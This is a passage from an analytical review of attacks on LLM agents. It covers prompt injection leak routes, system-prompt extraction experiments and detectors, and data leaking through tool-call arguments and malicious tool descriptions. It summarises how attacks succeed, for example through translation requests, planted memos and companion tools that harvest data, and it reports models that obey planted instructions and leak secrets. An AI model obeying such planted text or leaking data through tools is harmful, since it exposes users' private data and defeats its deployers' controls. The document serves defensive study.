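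Siu and colleagues present the framework as a specification of the information a defence would need, not as a working detector. Tracing an action to the text that caused it is an unsolved problem, and a second LLM can judge only approximately whether the action serves the user's goal. Siu and colleagues also don't claim that the four properties are complete. For instance, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder for one good reason and later open the folder to everyone for another. Each step can look harmless, but together they expose the file.

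### How reach grows with each tool

The range of things an agent can do can grow faster than its number of tools, because it can combine them. Everything a read tool returns goes into the context, and the model can copy anything in the context into the arguments of a later call. An agent with *r* read tools and *s* send tools therefore has *r* × *s* possible leak routes, each pairing one read tool with one send tool.

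Adding one send tool creates *r* new routes, one from each source the agent can already read. If the shop's agent could read customer records, orders, staff notes, supplier contracts and stock levels, a new email tool would open five routes. Adding one read tool creates *s* new routes, one to each existing send tool. Doubling the number of both read and send tools quadruples the number of routes. The system prompt and stored memory are also sources, and each adds one route per send tool.

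An attacker who can use a write tool, such as the refund tool, doesn't need a way to send data out, because the attacker gains from the change itself. Each write tool adds its own harm, which may be tiny or may exceed that of all the others combined. Some tools belong to more than one class. For example, an attacker can use an email tool both to send data out and to defraud a customer.

The number of possible sequences grows much faster. An agent with *n* tools has *n* choices for each call, so there are *nᵏ* possible sequences of *k* calls. The table applies both formulas to the shop's agent and adds a web tool as a further stage. The web tool counts as both a read tool and a send tool, because the address it requests can carry data.

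| The agent can | Read tools | Send tools | Write tools | Leak routes | Sequences of five calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also read customer records | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Also send email | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Also issue refunds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 243 |
| Also fetch any web address | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1,024 |

The web tool adds three leak routes and the refund tool adds none. With all four tools and 20 calls, there are more than one trillion possible sequences of tools, even before counting the arguments passed to them. If each tool accepted ten possible arguments, five calls could run in about 100 million ways. Nobody can test all of these in advance, which is a good reason to restrict the tools themselves.

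These counts are upper limits on what could happen and don't measure how likely it is. Two of the four leak routes in the last row start from web pages, which are usually public already. Most of the sequences are pointless, such as looking up the same record five times. An attacker must also get text into the agent's input, and the model must follow it. The expected loss is each route's probability multiplied by its harm, summed over all routes. A new tool adds terms to that sum, but many of them may be close to zero.

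In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 public tools on 1,360 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to LLMs. They tested the tools in use and found 487 that could bring in outside text, 406 that could read private data and 190 that could send data out. The last two groups alone form 406 × 190 = 77,140 pairs. No user installs all of these tools, so this total describes the whole collection rather than anyone's agent. Only two tools could do all three things, so nearly every attack route must combine tools that are unremarkable individually.

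The researchers then built ten chains, each with one tool for every job, and tried an attack ten times on each. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain of web fetching, file reading and email leaked data in eight of its ten attempts, while a chain that had to turn work plans into the name of a music collection never did. Zhao and colleagues think models are easier to lead through tools whose functions fit together.

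The choice of model also made a large difference, even with identical routes. On the web, file and email chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. The attempts used only three fixed wordings, so the zero results don't show how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fare against an attacker who adapts. Even for those wordings, zero leaks in 75 attempts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4%. The tests also let the agents run without human approval.

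These results suggest that the attack routes through one agent tend to succeed or fail together. All of them depend on the model obeying the planted text, and if it does, the attacker can choose among them.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The shop's email tool completes the first leak route. It also completes the combination that Willison (2025) warns against in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: the agent can read private data, takes in content that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside.

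An outsider can steal private data through an agent only if the agent can access that data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The outsider uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent. Without an outward channel, only the user who asked sees what the agent retrieves. When all three conditions are present, extracted data can leave through a tool call as well as in a reply.

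A single tool can meet more than one of the conditions. The shop's lookup tool returns both private data and untrusted content, because customers write parts of their own records. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can post, read private repositories, and publish changes that outsiders can see.

The outward channel is the hardest to recognise, and Willison calls the possibilities almost limitless. For example, an image loaded from an address the attacker chooses can carry data out. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of theft since 2023, and reports that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the outward channel. A vendor can do that in its own product, but not for users who connect tools from several suppliers.

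Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions, but the results from Zhao and colleagues show that how easy this is varies greatly by model. Willison's main argument doesn't depend on how easy it is. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse, and that stopping 95% of attacks would be a failing grade for a filter in web security, where attackers can keep trying. Removing one of the three conditions protects against theft by an outsider even when the model obeys every planted instruction.

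The rule covers only that kind of theft. A customer who types into the chat doesn't need the agent to have a tool that sends data out, because the agent's reply goes straight to them. An agent that reads strangers' reviews and can issue refunds is also dangerous, even if it holds no private data and can't send messages.

### Whether action always outranks leakage

Once an agent has tools, unauthorised actions can matter more than leaks, except when the leaked text is a credential. For example, one fraudulent refund costs the shop money, while a competitor who reads its refund policy gains very little.

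Willison describes an attacker who emails an AI assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages, then delete them. The assistant's tools only handle mail, but whoever receives a reset message may be able to take over the account it is for, such as one at a bank or on a company's servers. The attacker could then use that account's access as well as the assistant's.

The same can happen at the shop before the agent has any tools. Suppose the agent can only answer questions, but a developer has left the customer database's administrator key in its system prompt. Hijacking the agent achieves almost nothing, but a single reply could leak the key, which contains about 95 bits of information. The number of bits affects how quickly a secret can leak, but doesn't measure the harm it could do. Until someone revokes the key, an outsider could use it from another computer to copy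 every record and change every price, without having to persuade a model or get approval.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) divide attackers' goals into enablers, which give the attacker more power, and outcomes, which do the damage. They class privilege escalation as an enabler and data theft as an outcome, but their definition of data theft includes stolen API keys, which can start an attack as well as result from one. They note that credentials with overly broad permissions let attackers move from one system to another.

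Credentials can remain a risk long after an agent first sees them. Siu and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds administrator credentials while debugging and uses them four days later for an unrelated check on a live system. Tests that clear the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this delayed use.

A leak can be worse than an unauthorised action, even if the leaked data contains no credentials. The shop can reclaim a mistaken refund or cancel an order, but it can't undo the disclosure of 100,000 customers' phone numbers. Willison also reports that data disclosure is the prompt injection risk he has most often seen demonstrated, though this may be partly because researchers find it easiest to show.

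The harm a leaked credential can do depends on what it gives access to and where the shop keeps it. If the lookup software holds the database key and attaches it to each request itself, the key never enters the agent's context. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use the lookup tool within its limits but can't copy the key. If the key is in the context, anyone who copies it can bypass every limit the shop placed on the agent's tools.

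## Experiments on extracting system prompts, and what the prompts are worth

Developers who put confidential text in a system prompt often add an instruction not to reveal it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tested such an instruction on 363 models in their Nevan study, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026). These were all the text models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface.

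### One secret code in 363 models

Every model received the same short system prompt, with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. The attacker was an AI coding agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a researcher. A capture counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply. Software replaced the code with a placeholder before the agent saw the reply, so the agent couldn't carry it from one test to the next.

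The agent captured the code from 296 of the 346 models it could test, or 86%. The other 50 answered but had not output the code by the time the study ended. The researchers discarded a further 17 models because they couldn't test them, for instance because a model produced only audio.

At least 272 of 300 captures took one message, counting four models released after the researchers fixed their list. A single translation request worked on 116 models, even though the system prompt specifically ruled out translation. The query bound gives no protection here, because a single reply that repeats the code reveals all 95 bits of it.

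The remaining models were much harder. The agent worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59 captures. The researcher then steered it through roughly 2,700 more conversations, which produced one more capture. The models that had not revealed the code included recent flagships such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had revealed it. Age doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5 did not reveal the code but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did.

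Serpa and colleagues stress that one capture shows that a model can fail, but not how often it does. A model that reveals the code in one conversation out of 100 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent conversations. If it did, the researchers would count it the same as a model that always reveals the code. A pending model may still fail against a technique nobody tried. The researchers dropped each model from the queue after its first capture, so the capture counts can't be used to rank the techniques.

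The code had no meaning, and the prompt didn't present it as a password or a customer's data. Models might reveal a secret less often if the prompt made its purpose clear. The study didn't test this, and it involved no tools or outside documents.

### Scoring an extraction when the true prompt is unknown

Software could check Nevan's results because the researchers had chosen the code, but someone attacking a real product usually has no original prompt to compare with. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this problem on 41 commercial models as they stood in January 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

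Their attacker, JustAsk, is a coding agent with a fixed list of 28 techniques. Half of these take one message, and the others spread the request over several. The agent has 20 attempts per model, and each time it picks the technique *s* with the highest value of

UCB(*s*) = *r*ₛ + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*ₛ)

Here *r*ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, *n*ₛ is how often the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of attempts. The second term is large for techniques the agent has rarely used, so the agent keeps testing alternatives instead of repeating the first one that works.

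Zheng and colleagues scored the results with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Two texts with similar meanings get a similarity close to 1. The consistency score averages the similarity between answers obtained with the same technique and the similarity between answers obtained with different techniques. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction, and all 41 models reached it. The result depends heavily on that threshold, since 73% of the models would pass at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

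There is some evidence that consistency tracks accuracy. In tests where the researchers knew the true prompt, the two had a correlation of 0.94. JustAsk also recovered a prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast that had a similarity of 0.89 with the one that xAI, the model's developer, had published.

However, a model reached through a bare API may have no system prompt and still give consistent answers, because it can describe its trained habits in much the same way each time. In the paper's worked example, two answers with a similarity of 0.891 both say that the assistant is helpful and honest and declines harmful requests, which nearly any assistant would say. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer, and six of them never gave the right one.

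Zheng and colleagues describe their results as full or near-complete recovery, but they class only 2% of the extractions as verbatim, representing one model, Grok. Another 29% contain detailed rules and priorities, and 68% contain only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

The result for Claude Code is better supported. The main agent revealed its instructions when asked directly. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, refused at first, but the main agent persuaded them to reveal theirs. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens. One had a similarity of 0.94 with text that others had recovered from Claude Code's software package, which every user downloads.

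The researchers also gave four frontier models known prompts and measured how closely the extracted text matched them. With no protection, the average similarity was 0.719. A plain instruction not to share the configuration lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it. A much longer instruction that described the attack techniques lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

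### Surveys of custom GPTs

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested prompt extraction on custom GPTs in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions, files and connections to outside services and offers to others in OpenAI's GPT Store. The researchers took a random 5% sample from a collection of 349,000 custom GPTs and removed those that were no longer available, which left 14,904. They then used an automated tool to send them prepared requests. According to the paper's abstract, 92.20% leaked their system prompts, but its list of contributions puts the figure at 92.90%.

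Two other surveys also found high extraction rates. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that more than 98.8% of 10,000 custom GPTs revealed their instructions in response to at least one of the prompts tried, and that multi-round conversations worked on half of the rest. Basic attacks still worked on 77.5% of the GPTs whose developers had added a defence. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) reports successful extraction from more than 80% of the most popular GPTs.

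The surveys used different samples and requests, so the gap between 80% and 98.8% is weak evidence about which GPTs are safer. They all date from 2025, and several OpenAI models released since then were among those that did not reveal the code in Nevan. Even so, the surveys are good evidence that most developers who published a custom GPT could not rely on its instructions staying private.

Attackers can also extract the contents of tools and files. Wu and colleagues obtained the contents of custom tools and uploaded files with a 100% success rate. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that users can download a GPT's files when its developer has switched on the tool that runs code. If a developer uploads a price list and switches on that tool to draw charts, users may therefore be able to download the price list.

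### Longer prompts and hidden text

An agent's system prompt is often much longer than a chatbot's, and the user may see only the agent's actions, not the model's text. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested how these two differences affect extraction. They assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens |
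|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role for the model to play | 100 |
| 2 | A role, plus either an output format or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A role, a format, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | The same, with safety rules and defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Real prompts from commercial services | 4,000 or more |

An older attack that asks for the instructions recovered less as the level rose. A short persona fits in one answer, but a single request for a long prompt may return only some of its parts or a loose summary. Agents also make extraction harder by hiding text. Li and colleagues write the visible output as *y* = *f*(LLM(*x* | *θ*)), where *x* is the query, *θ* is the system prompt and *f* is whatever the surrounding software does to the model's text. In a simple chatbot *f* changes nothing, but in an agent it may reduce a page of reasoning to one click. The older attack recovered less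 when the researchers used a script to strip out the reasoning and tool calls and return only the final answer.

The paper's own attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a generic template with places for the role, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. It first drafts the whole prompt and then works on each part separately. After each reply, one LLM updates the draft and lists what is still missing, and another writes the next query to elicit the missing parts. The attack stops when new replies add few new words and the list of missing parts stops changing.

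Li and colleagues call the share of new words "information gain", but this differs from mutual information, which measures leakage in bits. Their measure counts invented words as much as recovered ones. They therefore restart the search when the draft keeps gaining words but the list of gaps has stopped changing, which they take as a sign that the model is making things up.

### Why word overlap misleads

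Researchers often score an extracted prompt by the words it shares with the original, but a copy can score high even when its meaning is wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A copy that tells the agent to *refuse* all three tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, because it repeats most of the words in the same order. A short, structured copy with the right meaning scores 27. Kaneko and Baldwin counted an extraction as successful if it scored at least 80 on the same measure, so they would have counted the copy with the reversed meaning as a success.

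Li and colleagues therefore add a measure called structural keyword matching. An LLM lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as the system's name, its tools, their parameters and its constraints. The score is the percentage of these terms that the extracted version contains. On chatbots running GPT-4o, ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the keywords on average, against 20% for the best older attack, even though the older attack had the higher ROUGE-L score.

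The researchers also attacked six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer by reading the screen, tapping and typing. They displayed their queries on a web page, and the agent typed its answers into a text field on the same page, where the attacker could read them. This extraction therefore depended on the agent taking an action, typing into the page.

Five older attacks, each tried on six agents, recovered no keywords in 24 of the 30 combinations. ExtraHerO recovered some keywords from every agent, ranging from 4% on SeeAct, whose tool descriptions are very long, to 77% on MobileAgent. The researchers made extraction easier by restarting the session whenever an agent refused or ended its task. The owner of a hostile website couldn't do that unless the user came back.

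These results also give reason to distrust similarity of meaning as a score, because a text can evidently be close in meaning to the prompt without containing any of the names or rules that make the prompt useful. One older attack on MobileAgent reached a similarity of 74 out of 100 without recovering a single keyword.

The 6.0% reduction that Zheng and colleagues found may understate how much detail a plain instruction protects, because they measured only similarity. When Li and colleagues told their chatbots not to reveal the prompt, the similarity of ExtraHerO's extractions fell by only 11%, from 81.41 to 72.64, but the share of keywords recovered fell by 71%, from 49.90% to 14.60%. A plain instruction is still weak protection for a password, as the 296 captures in Nevan show.

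### Detecting extraction queries

A developer can also look for extraction attempts before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that reads users' messages but not the system prompt or the replies. A small language model first scores each message by itself and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then compares the messages within a session, because an attacker may spread an extraction over many requests that each look harmless.

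AdvGuard links each new message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and adds up the similarities in each connected group. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals. An honest user who keeps revising an essay also sends many similar messages, so a neural network examines the pattern of links before AdvGuard blocks anyone. On one collection of real conversations, this step cut the false alarm rate from 6.70% to 3.18%.

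AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the extraction queries across four families of attack hidden in ordinary traffic, and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of legitimate ones. Nayan and colleagues also placed it in front of four open models and ran two attacks that adapt to each reply. These attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The four models were small or old, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

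The comparison between messages starts only when a group contains 30 messages. At least 272 of Nevan's captures took one message, so only the first check could have stopped them. That check caught more than 95% of attempts in one set of tests but 69% in another. Nayan and colleagues used only English prompts, whereas 170 of Nevan's 300 captures involved another language.

AdvGuard also can't link accounts that belong to one attacker. It doesn't monitor instructions that arrive through documents or tools, so it would miss the web page that Li and colleagues used against their agents.

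False alarms would probably matter more in practice than in these tests, where one query in ten was an attack. Suppose the online shop's support agent receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are extraction attempts. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the shop would turn away about 200 legitimate messages to stop those ten. That may not be worth doing if the prompt contains only the returns policy.

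### Whether a stolen prompt helps an attacker act

The price would be easier to justify if a stolen prompt helped an attacker to misuse the agent's tools. Li and colleagues measure this help as adversarial utility, which is the increase in the success rate of a later prompt injection:

adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

They tested it on the chatbots with ExtraHerO and five older attacks. One of the five simply asks for the prompt. Two others, output2prompt and PRSA, infer it from a model's ordinary answers. RememberTheStart gets the model to continue the prompt's opening words, and T-GPS repeatedly revises a draft.

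| Source of the extracted prompt | Keywords recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 points |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% | 39.3 points |
| Plain request | 16.5% | 54.0% | 40.7 points |
| RememberTheStart | 20.0% | 66.7% | 53.3 points |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% | 57.3 points |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9% | 76.7% | 63.3 points |

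The rise from 13.3% to 76.7% is very large, but the injection only had to make the chatbot print a fixed phrase, much like the hijacking tests of 2022. It did not move money or take data out of the system. (The abstract's figure of 6.0% for chatbots is ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS, not the gain from having a prompt.)

The comparison also changed two things at once. Without an extracted prompt, the injection bluntly told the model to ignore its instructions. With one, it used a different request and added the extracted text, so some of the gain may come from the better request. The output2prompt row supports this, because that method recovered almost none of the keywords and still raised the success rate by 27 points. T-GPS also recovered fewer keywords than a plain request for the prompt but helped the attacker more.

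Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that an injection needs only a few important constraints from the prompt and can work despite errors in the rest. A test to separate the two explanations would keep the request the same and compare the true prompt with a made-up one of similar length. If the made-up prompt worked as well, there would be no point in stealing the real one.

For the six agents, the attacker's goal was to make the agent end its task early, which inconveniences the user but steals nothing. An LLM read the extracted prompt, found the name of the action that stops the agent, and put it into the injection. Li and colleagues show the success rates in a chart and report an average improvement of 30.5% over the older attacks. This figure again measures the lead over other methods, not the gain from having the prompt.

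BrowserUse, an agent that controls a web browser, came closer to a harmful action than the other agents. ExtraHerO's injection worked less well on it, but the extracted prompt revealed the command for opening a tab, which the researchers used to send the agent to a page of their choice. BrowserUse is open source, so an attacker could have read its commands without extracting anything.

### Is a system prompt worth protecting?

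OWASP holds that a system prompt is worth almost nothing to an attacker because it should contain no secrets, and Serpa and colleagues reach the same position from their results. They advise developers to leave out anything they would not want exposed and to enforce important rules outside the model. Companies sometimes reveal prompts themselves, as xAI did with Grok's, and Li and colleagues drew some of the material for the fifth level of their tests from public collections of extracted prompts. Zheng and colleagues add that API keys rarely appear in production prompts.

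Zheng and colleagues nevertheless regard extraction as reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies a target before the main attack. A prompt may reveal which tools an agent has, when it makes exceptions to its rules and what it refuses to do. An attacker who learns that the shop's agent approves refunds under $50 without a photograph knows to ask for $49 and omit the photograph.

This knowledge helps the attacker only if the model enforces the rule. If the payment software checks that the parcel has come back, knowing the agent's instructions doesn't get the attacker a refund. The stolen prompt can make an injection more likely to succeed, but it doesn't expand what the agent's tools will do.

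The value of an extracted prompt also depends on how many tries the attacker has. If each injection without it works 13.3% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker in the chat window has a 76% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. One attempt with ExtraHerO's extracted prompt has about the same chance, so extracting the prompt saves that attacker nine messages. The prompt is worth more to someone who plants a single note in a delivery record and gets only one try.

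That attacker can also use the prompt to practise attacks. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the custom GPTs from the information they had extracted and tested attacks and defences on the copies. An outsider could similarly extract the prompt of the shop's agent in an ordinary customer chat, then try injections on a private copy until one works. A copy that lacks the shop's real tools and data won't behave identically, but it gives an indirect attacker some of the feedback that normally only a direct attacker has.

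The reconnaissance view is therefore plausible for agents whose models decide on valuable actions, though experiments so far don't show how much knowing the prompt helps an attacker cause those actions. There is a stronger case for moving passwords and refund limits into ordinary software than for keeping the prompt secret, because the software protects the shop even after someone has read the whole prompt. A developer who sells the prompt has a separate reason to hide it, because a competitor who extracts a custom GPT's instructions can publish a copy without using any tools.

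## Experiments on leaks that travel through tool calls

Suppose an employee asks the shop's support agent to book a courier for a late parcel. The booking tool needs the customer's address and has a free-text field for notes. If the agent fills that field with the customer's phone number and order history, the tool call that books the courier also leaks this data. The parcel arrives, the agent reports success, and the employee never sees what the agent sent.

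### Access to a value and authority to send it

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, distinguish access to a value from authority to send it. The shop's agent may read an address to arrange a delivery, but that doesn't entitle it to give the address to an advertising service. Ordinary tool permissions can't express this difference, because they control whether an agent may call a tool, not which values it may put in the call. In the paper's definition, a violation occurs when

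present(*d*, context) and generated(*d*, *f*) and not allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

Here *d* is the value, *s* is its source, *p* is the purpose of the call, *r* is the recipient, and *f* is the field the model puts the value in. The same address can therefore be allowed in one call and forbidden in another.

The researchers asked five models to draft a product offer for an invented company. The prompt contained a made-up person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a privacy policy and the format of the tool call. In most tests it also contained a memo of the kind an attacker might plant, claiming that the offer needed the personal details. The tests used six levels of pressure, from no memo to one in which a compliance manager overrides the policy. Combining these with four privacy policies gave 24 calls per model, or 120 in total. A call counted as a leak if its arguments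 contained an exact copy of any of the four values.

| Privacy policy in the prompt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 66.7% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four values | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 46.7% |
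| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 26.7% |
| All policies | 62.5% | 45.8% | 75.0% | 45.8% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The strictest policy stopped the leaks on both DeepSeek models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often under it as with no policy. Each cell has only six calls, too few to rank the models reliably. Haiku's low rate is especially doubtful because the software couldn't read 10 of its 24 replies as tool calls, and these counted as no leak. Five of the other 14 leaked (36%).

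The 60 calls that leaked contained an average of 3.25 of the profile's four values. With no policy in the prompt, both DeepSeek models leaked even in the test without a memo. An empty field in the tool's format was apparently enough to cause a leak without an attacker.

This study transmitted no personal data. The people were invented, and the researchers captured the proposed calls on their own computer without running them. The results show what models write into tool calls. Software could still block such a call, as a monitor proposed in the paper would.

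A monitor that checks only the model's prose could miss these leaks. The two DeepSeek models made 26 leaking calls, and none of their replies contained the markers the researchers used to detect a model explaining that it was making an exception to the policy.

A call can also reveal a value without copying it. In a separate test on the DeepSeek models, the researchers set a person's income to one of three amounts and checked whether the product tier in the offer changed. When the policy prohibited using income, the tier stayed the same in all 60 calls. When the policy allowed the tier to depend on income, the models followed the rule every time. The income never appeared in those calls, but the tier carried log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits of information about it, enough to identify which of the three amounts the person earned.

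### Tools designed to collect the context

An attacker can also publish the tool that receives the data. A tool's code can't normally read the agent's context, because it gets only the arguments the model passes to it. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for stealing the context this way. The agent must choose the malicious tool and put the context into the arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. If the tool runs on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the arguments as soon as the agent calls it.

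Earlier attacks had concentrated on the first and third conditions. To meet the second, the researchers trained a small model to write names and descriptions for malicious tools. They tried each description on an agent serving one of 800 simulated users and scored the result:

reward = 0 if the agent ignores the tool, and 1 + *R* if it calls the tool

*R* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how completely the arguments reproduce the context. Training with this reward favours descriptions that lead the agent to call the tool and pass it a full copy of the context. These descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the work and the extra information as necessary for a correct result, and they contain no obvious malicious command.

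On 200 new simulated users, the agent called the malicious tool in 92% of tests when the target was the user's prompt, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. The arguments it passed to the tool reproduced the prompt almost word for word (a similarity of 0.99 out of 1) and the history less exactly (0.85), and they contained 65% of the tool names. ToolHijacker, an older attack designed only to get a tool chosen, got its tool called nearly as often, in 85% of tests on user prompts, but its copy of the prompt was less exact (0.74).

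The simulated agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but the same descriptions also worked on larger models. GPT-5.1 called the tool in 71% of the tests on user prompts. The attack was much weaker against Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tests. This may be partly because the malicious tool was one of 20 there, while the simulated users had only three to five harmless tools. In the tests on tool lists, the attack became less effective as the number of harmless tools grew. A 22% rate is still a concern because an installed tool can be chosen on any later request.

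The attack works only if the user first installs the tool, and automated checks may not prevent that. Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on the malicious tool descriptions, and each missed at least 97% of them. The tools ran harmless stand-in code, so they didn't send data to an attacker in this study either.

### Harvesting data from other tools

A malicious tool can also target the data that one particular tool handles. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues (NDSS security conference, February 2026), calls this cross-tool harvesting. The malicious tool is presented as a way to prepare the other tool's input or check its output, so the agent has a reason to call it just before or after that tool.

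In one example, a financial news tool needed a company's stock symbol, and a malicious tool was presented as a way to look it up. Agents used the malicious tool even when the model could supply the symbol without it. Another malicious tool was presented as a way to check a location against the user's current address, and agents supplied the address if they had it.

Chord is a program that writes a malicious companion for an ordinary tool and tests whether an agent uses it. The researchers ran it on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. Chord tested each companion in up to two positions, before and after the target tool, with five rounds in each.

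| Result in at least one round | Tools | Share of all 66 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called the malicious companion | 50 | 76% |
| The companion also obtained data | 48 | 73% |
| The companion also falsified data | 45 | 68% |

The 66 tools were the targets and weren't malicious. The paper's introduction presents the harvesting figure as a share of the hijacked tools, but its results show the figure is a share of all 66. Of the 50 tools a companion could attach itself to, 48 (96%) lost data.

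One success in five rounds is a generous standard, because a companion that works only 10% of the time has a 41% chance of meeting it in one position. But many attacks were more reliable than that. For companions that ran before the target, the median success rate for harvesting was 100% on LangChain tools and 80% on LlamaIndex tools. For those that ran after it, the medians were 30% on LangChain and 60% on LlamaIndex.

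The harvested data varied greatly in value, from home addresses, medical searches and document contents to the names of public companies. The number of vulnerable tools therefore doesn't show how much harm the attacks could do.

Four existing defences did little to stop the harvesting in a smaller test on ten tools. When companions ran before their targets, they obtained data in 49% of attempts without a defence and in 50% to 59% with one. The researchers think this is because the companions do what they claim to do, so their output looks normal.

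A malicious tool of this kind is effectively a new send tool, so data from any source the agent can read could leak through it. If the shop installed an address checker from an unknown supplier, its agent could give customers' details to that supplier even if the agent had no email tool.

### The same secret with and without tools

*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding tools makes a model more likely to leak a secret. In every test, the secret was a four-digit number that the system prompt told the model to protect. In the baseline, the model had no tools and the number was in the system prompt.

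In the one-tool tests, the number was in a cloud drive, calendar, mailbox or set of notes, and an attacker posing as the user told the agent to fetch it. In the two-tool tests, the attacker planted an instruction in one tool's data telling the agent to get the number from another tool. The researchers made 100 attempts with each combination of tools. The table gives the average leak rates for agents whose prompts included the instructions for using tools.

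| Model | No tools | One tool | Two tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 16.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 30.8% | 17.3% |
| Phi 3 14B | 2% | 56.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 69.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1% | 32.3% | 6.1% |

Every model in the table leaked more often with tools, by as much as 73 percentage points with one tool and 49 with two. Tools did not always increase leaks in another set of tests, where the models relied on their built-in training for using tools. In those tests, for example, Llama 3.1 70B leaked in 27.9% of the two-tool attempts, below its baseline of 39%.

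A four-digit number holds about 13 bits whether it is in the system prompt or a calendar, so adding tools didn't raise the limit on what an attacker could learn about it. Adding tools did usually make the number easier to obtain, but the cause is uncertain because the tests also changed where the number was and how the attacker asked for it. In the baseline, the number was next to the order to protect it, which may have helped the agent keep it secret. Tests with two tools generally leaked less than tests with one, perhaps because the agent had to complete more steps and the attacker's instruction no longer came from the user.

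The researchers counted a leak whenever the number appeared in the agent's response. In the two-tool tests, that response would normally go to the user, not to the outsider who planted the instruction.

A separate demonstration tested the whole route, using Gmail and Google Drive. The user asked the agent to summarise an email, and the email told the agent to find a secret in the user's Drive and send it to the attacker. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each did so in 99 of 100 attempts. When the system prompt prohibited sharing confidential data, the rates fell to 34% and 21%. The attacker then disguised the instruction, for example by translating it, and the rates rose to 97% and 94%. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the demonstration shows that an attacker can obtain a file that wasn't in the context when the attack began.

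### Why agents protected passwords but not balances

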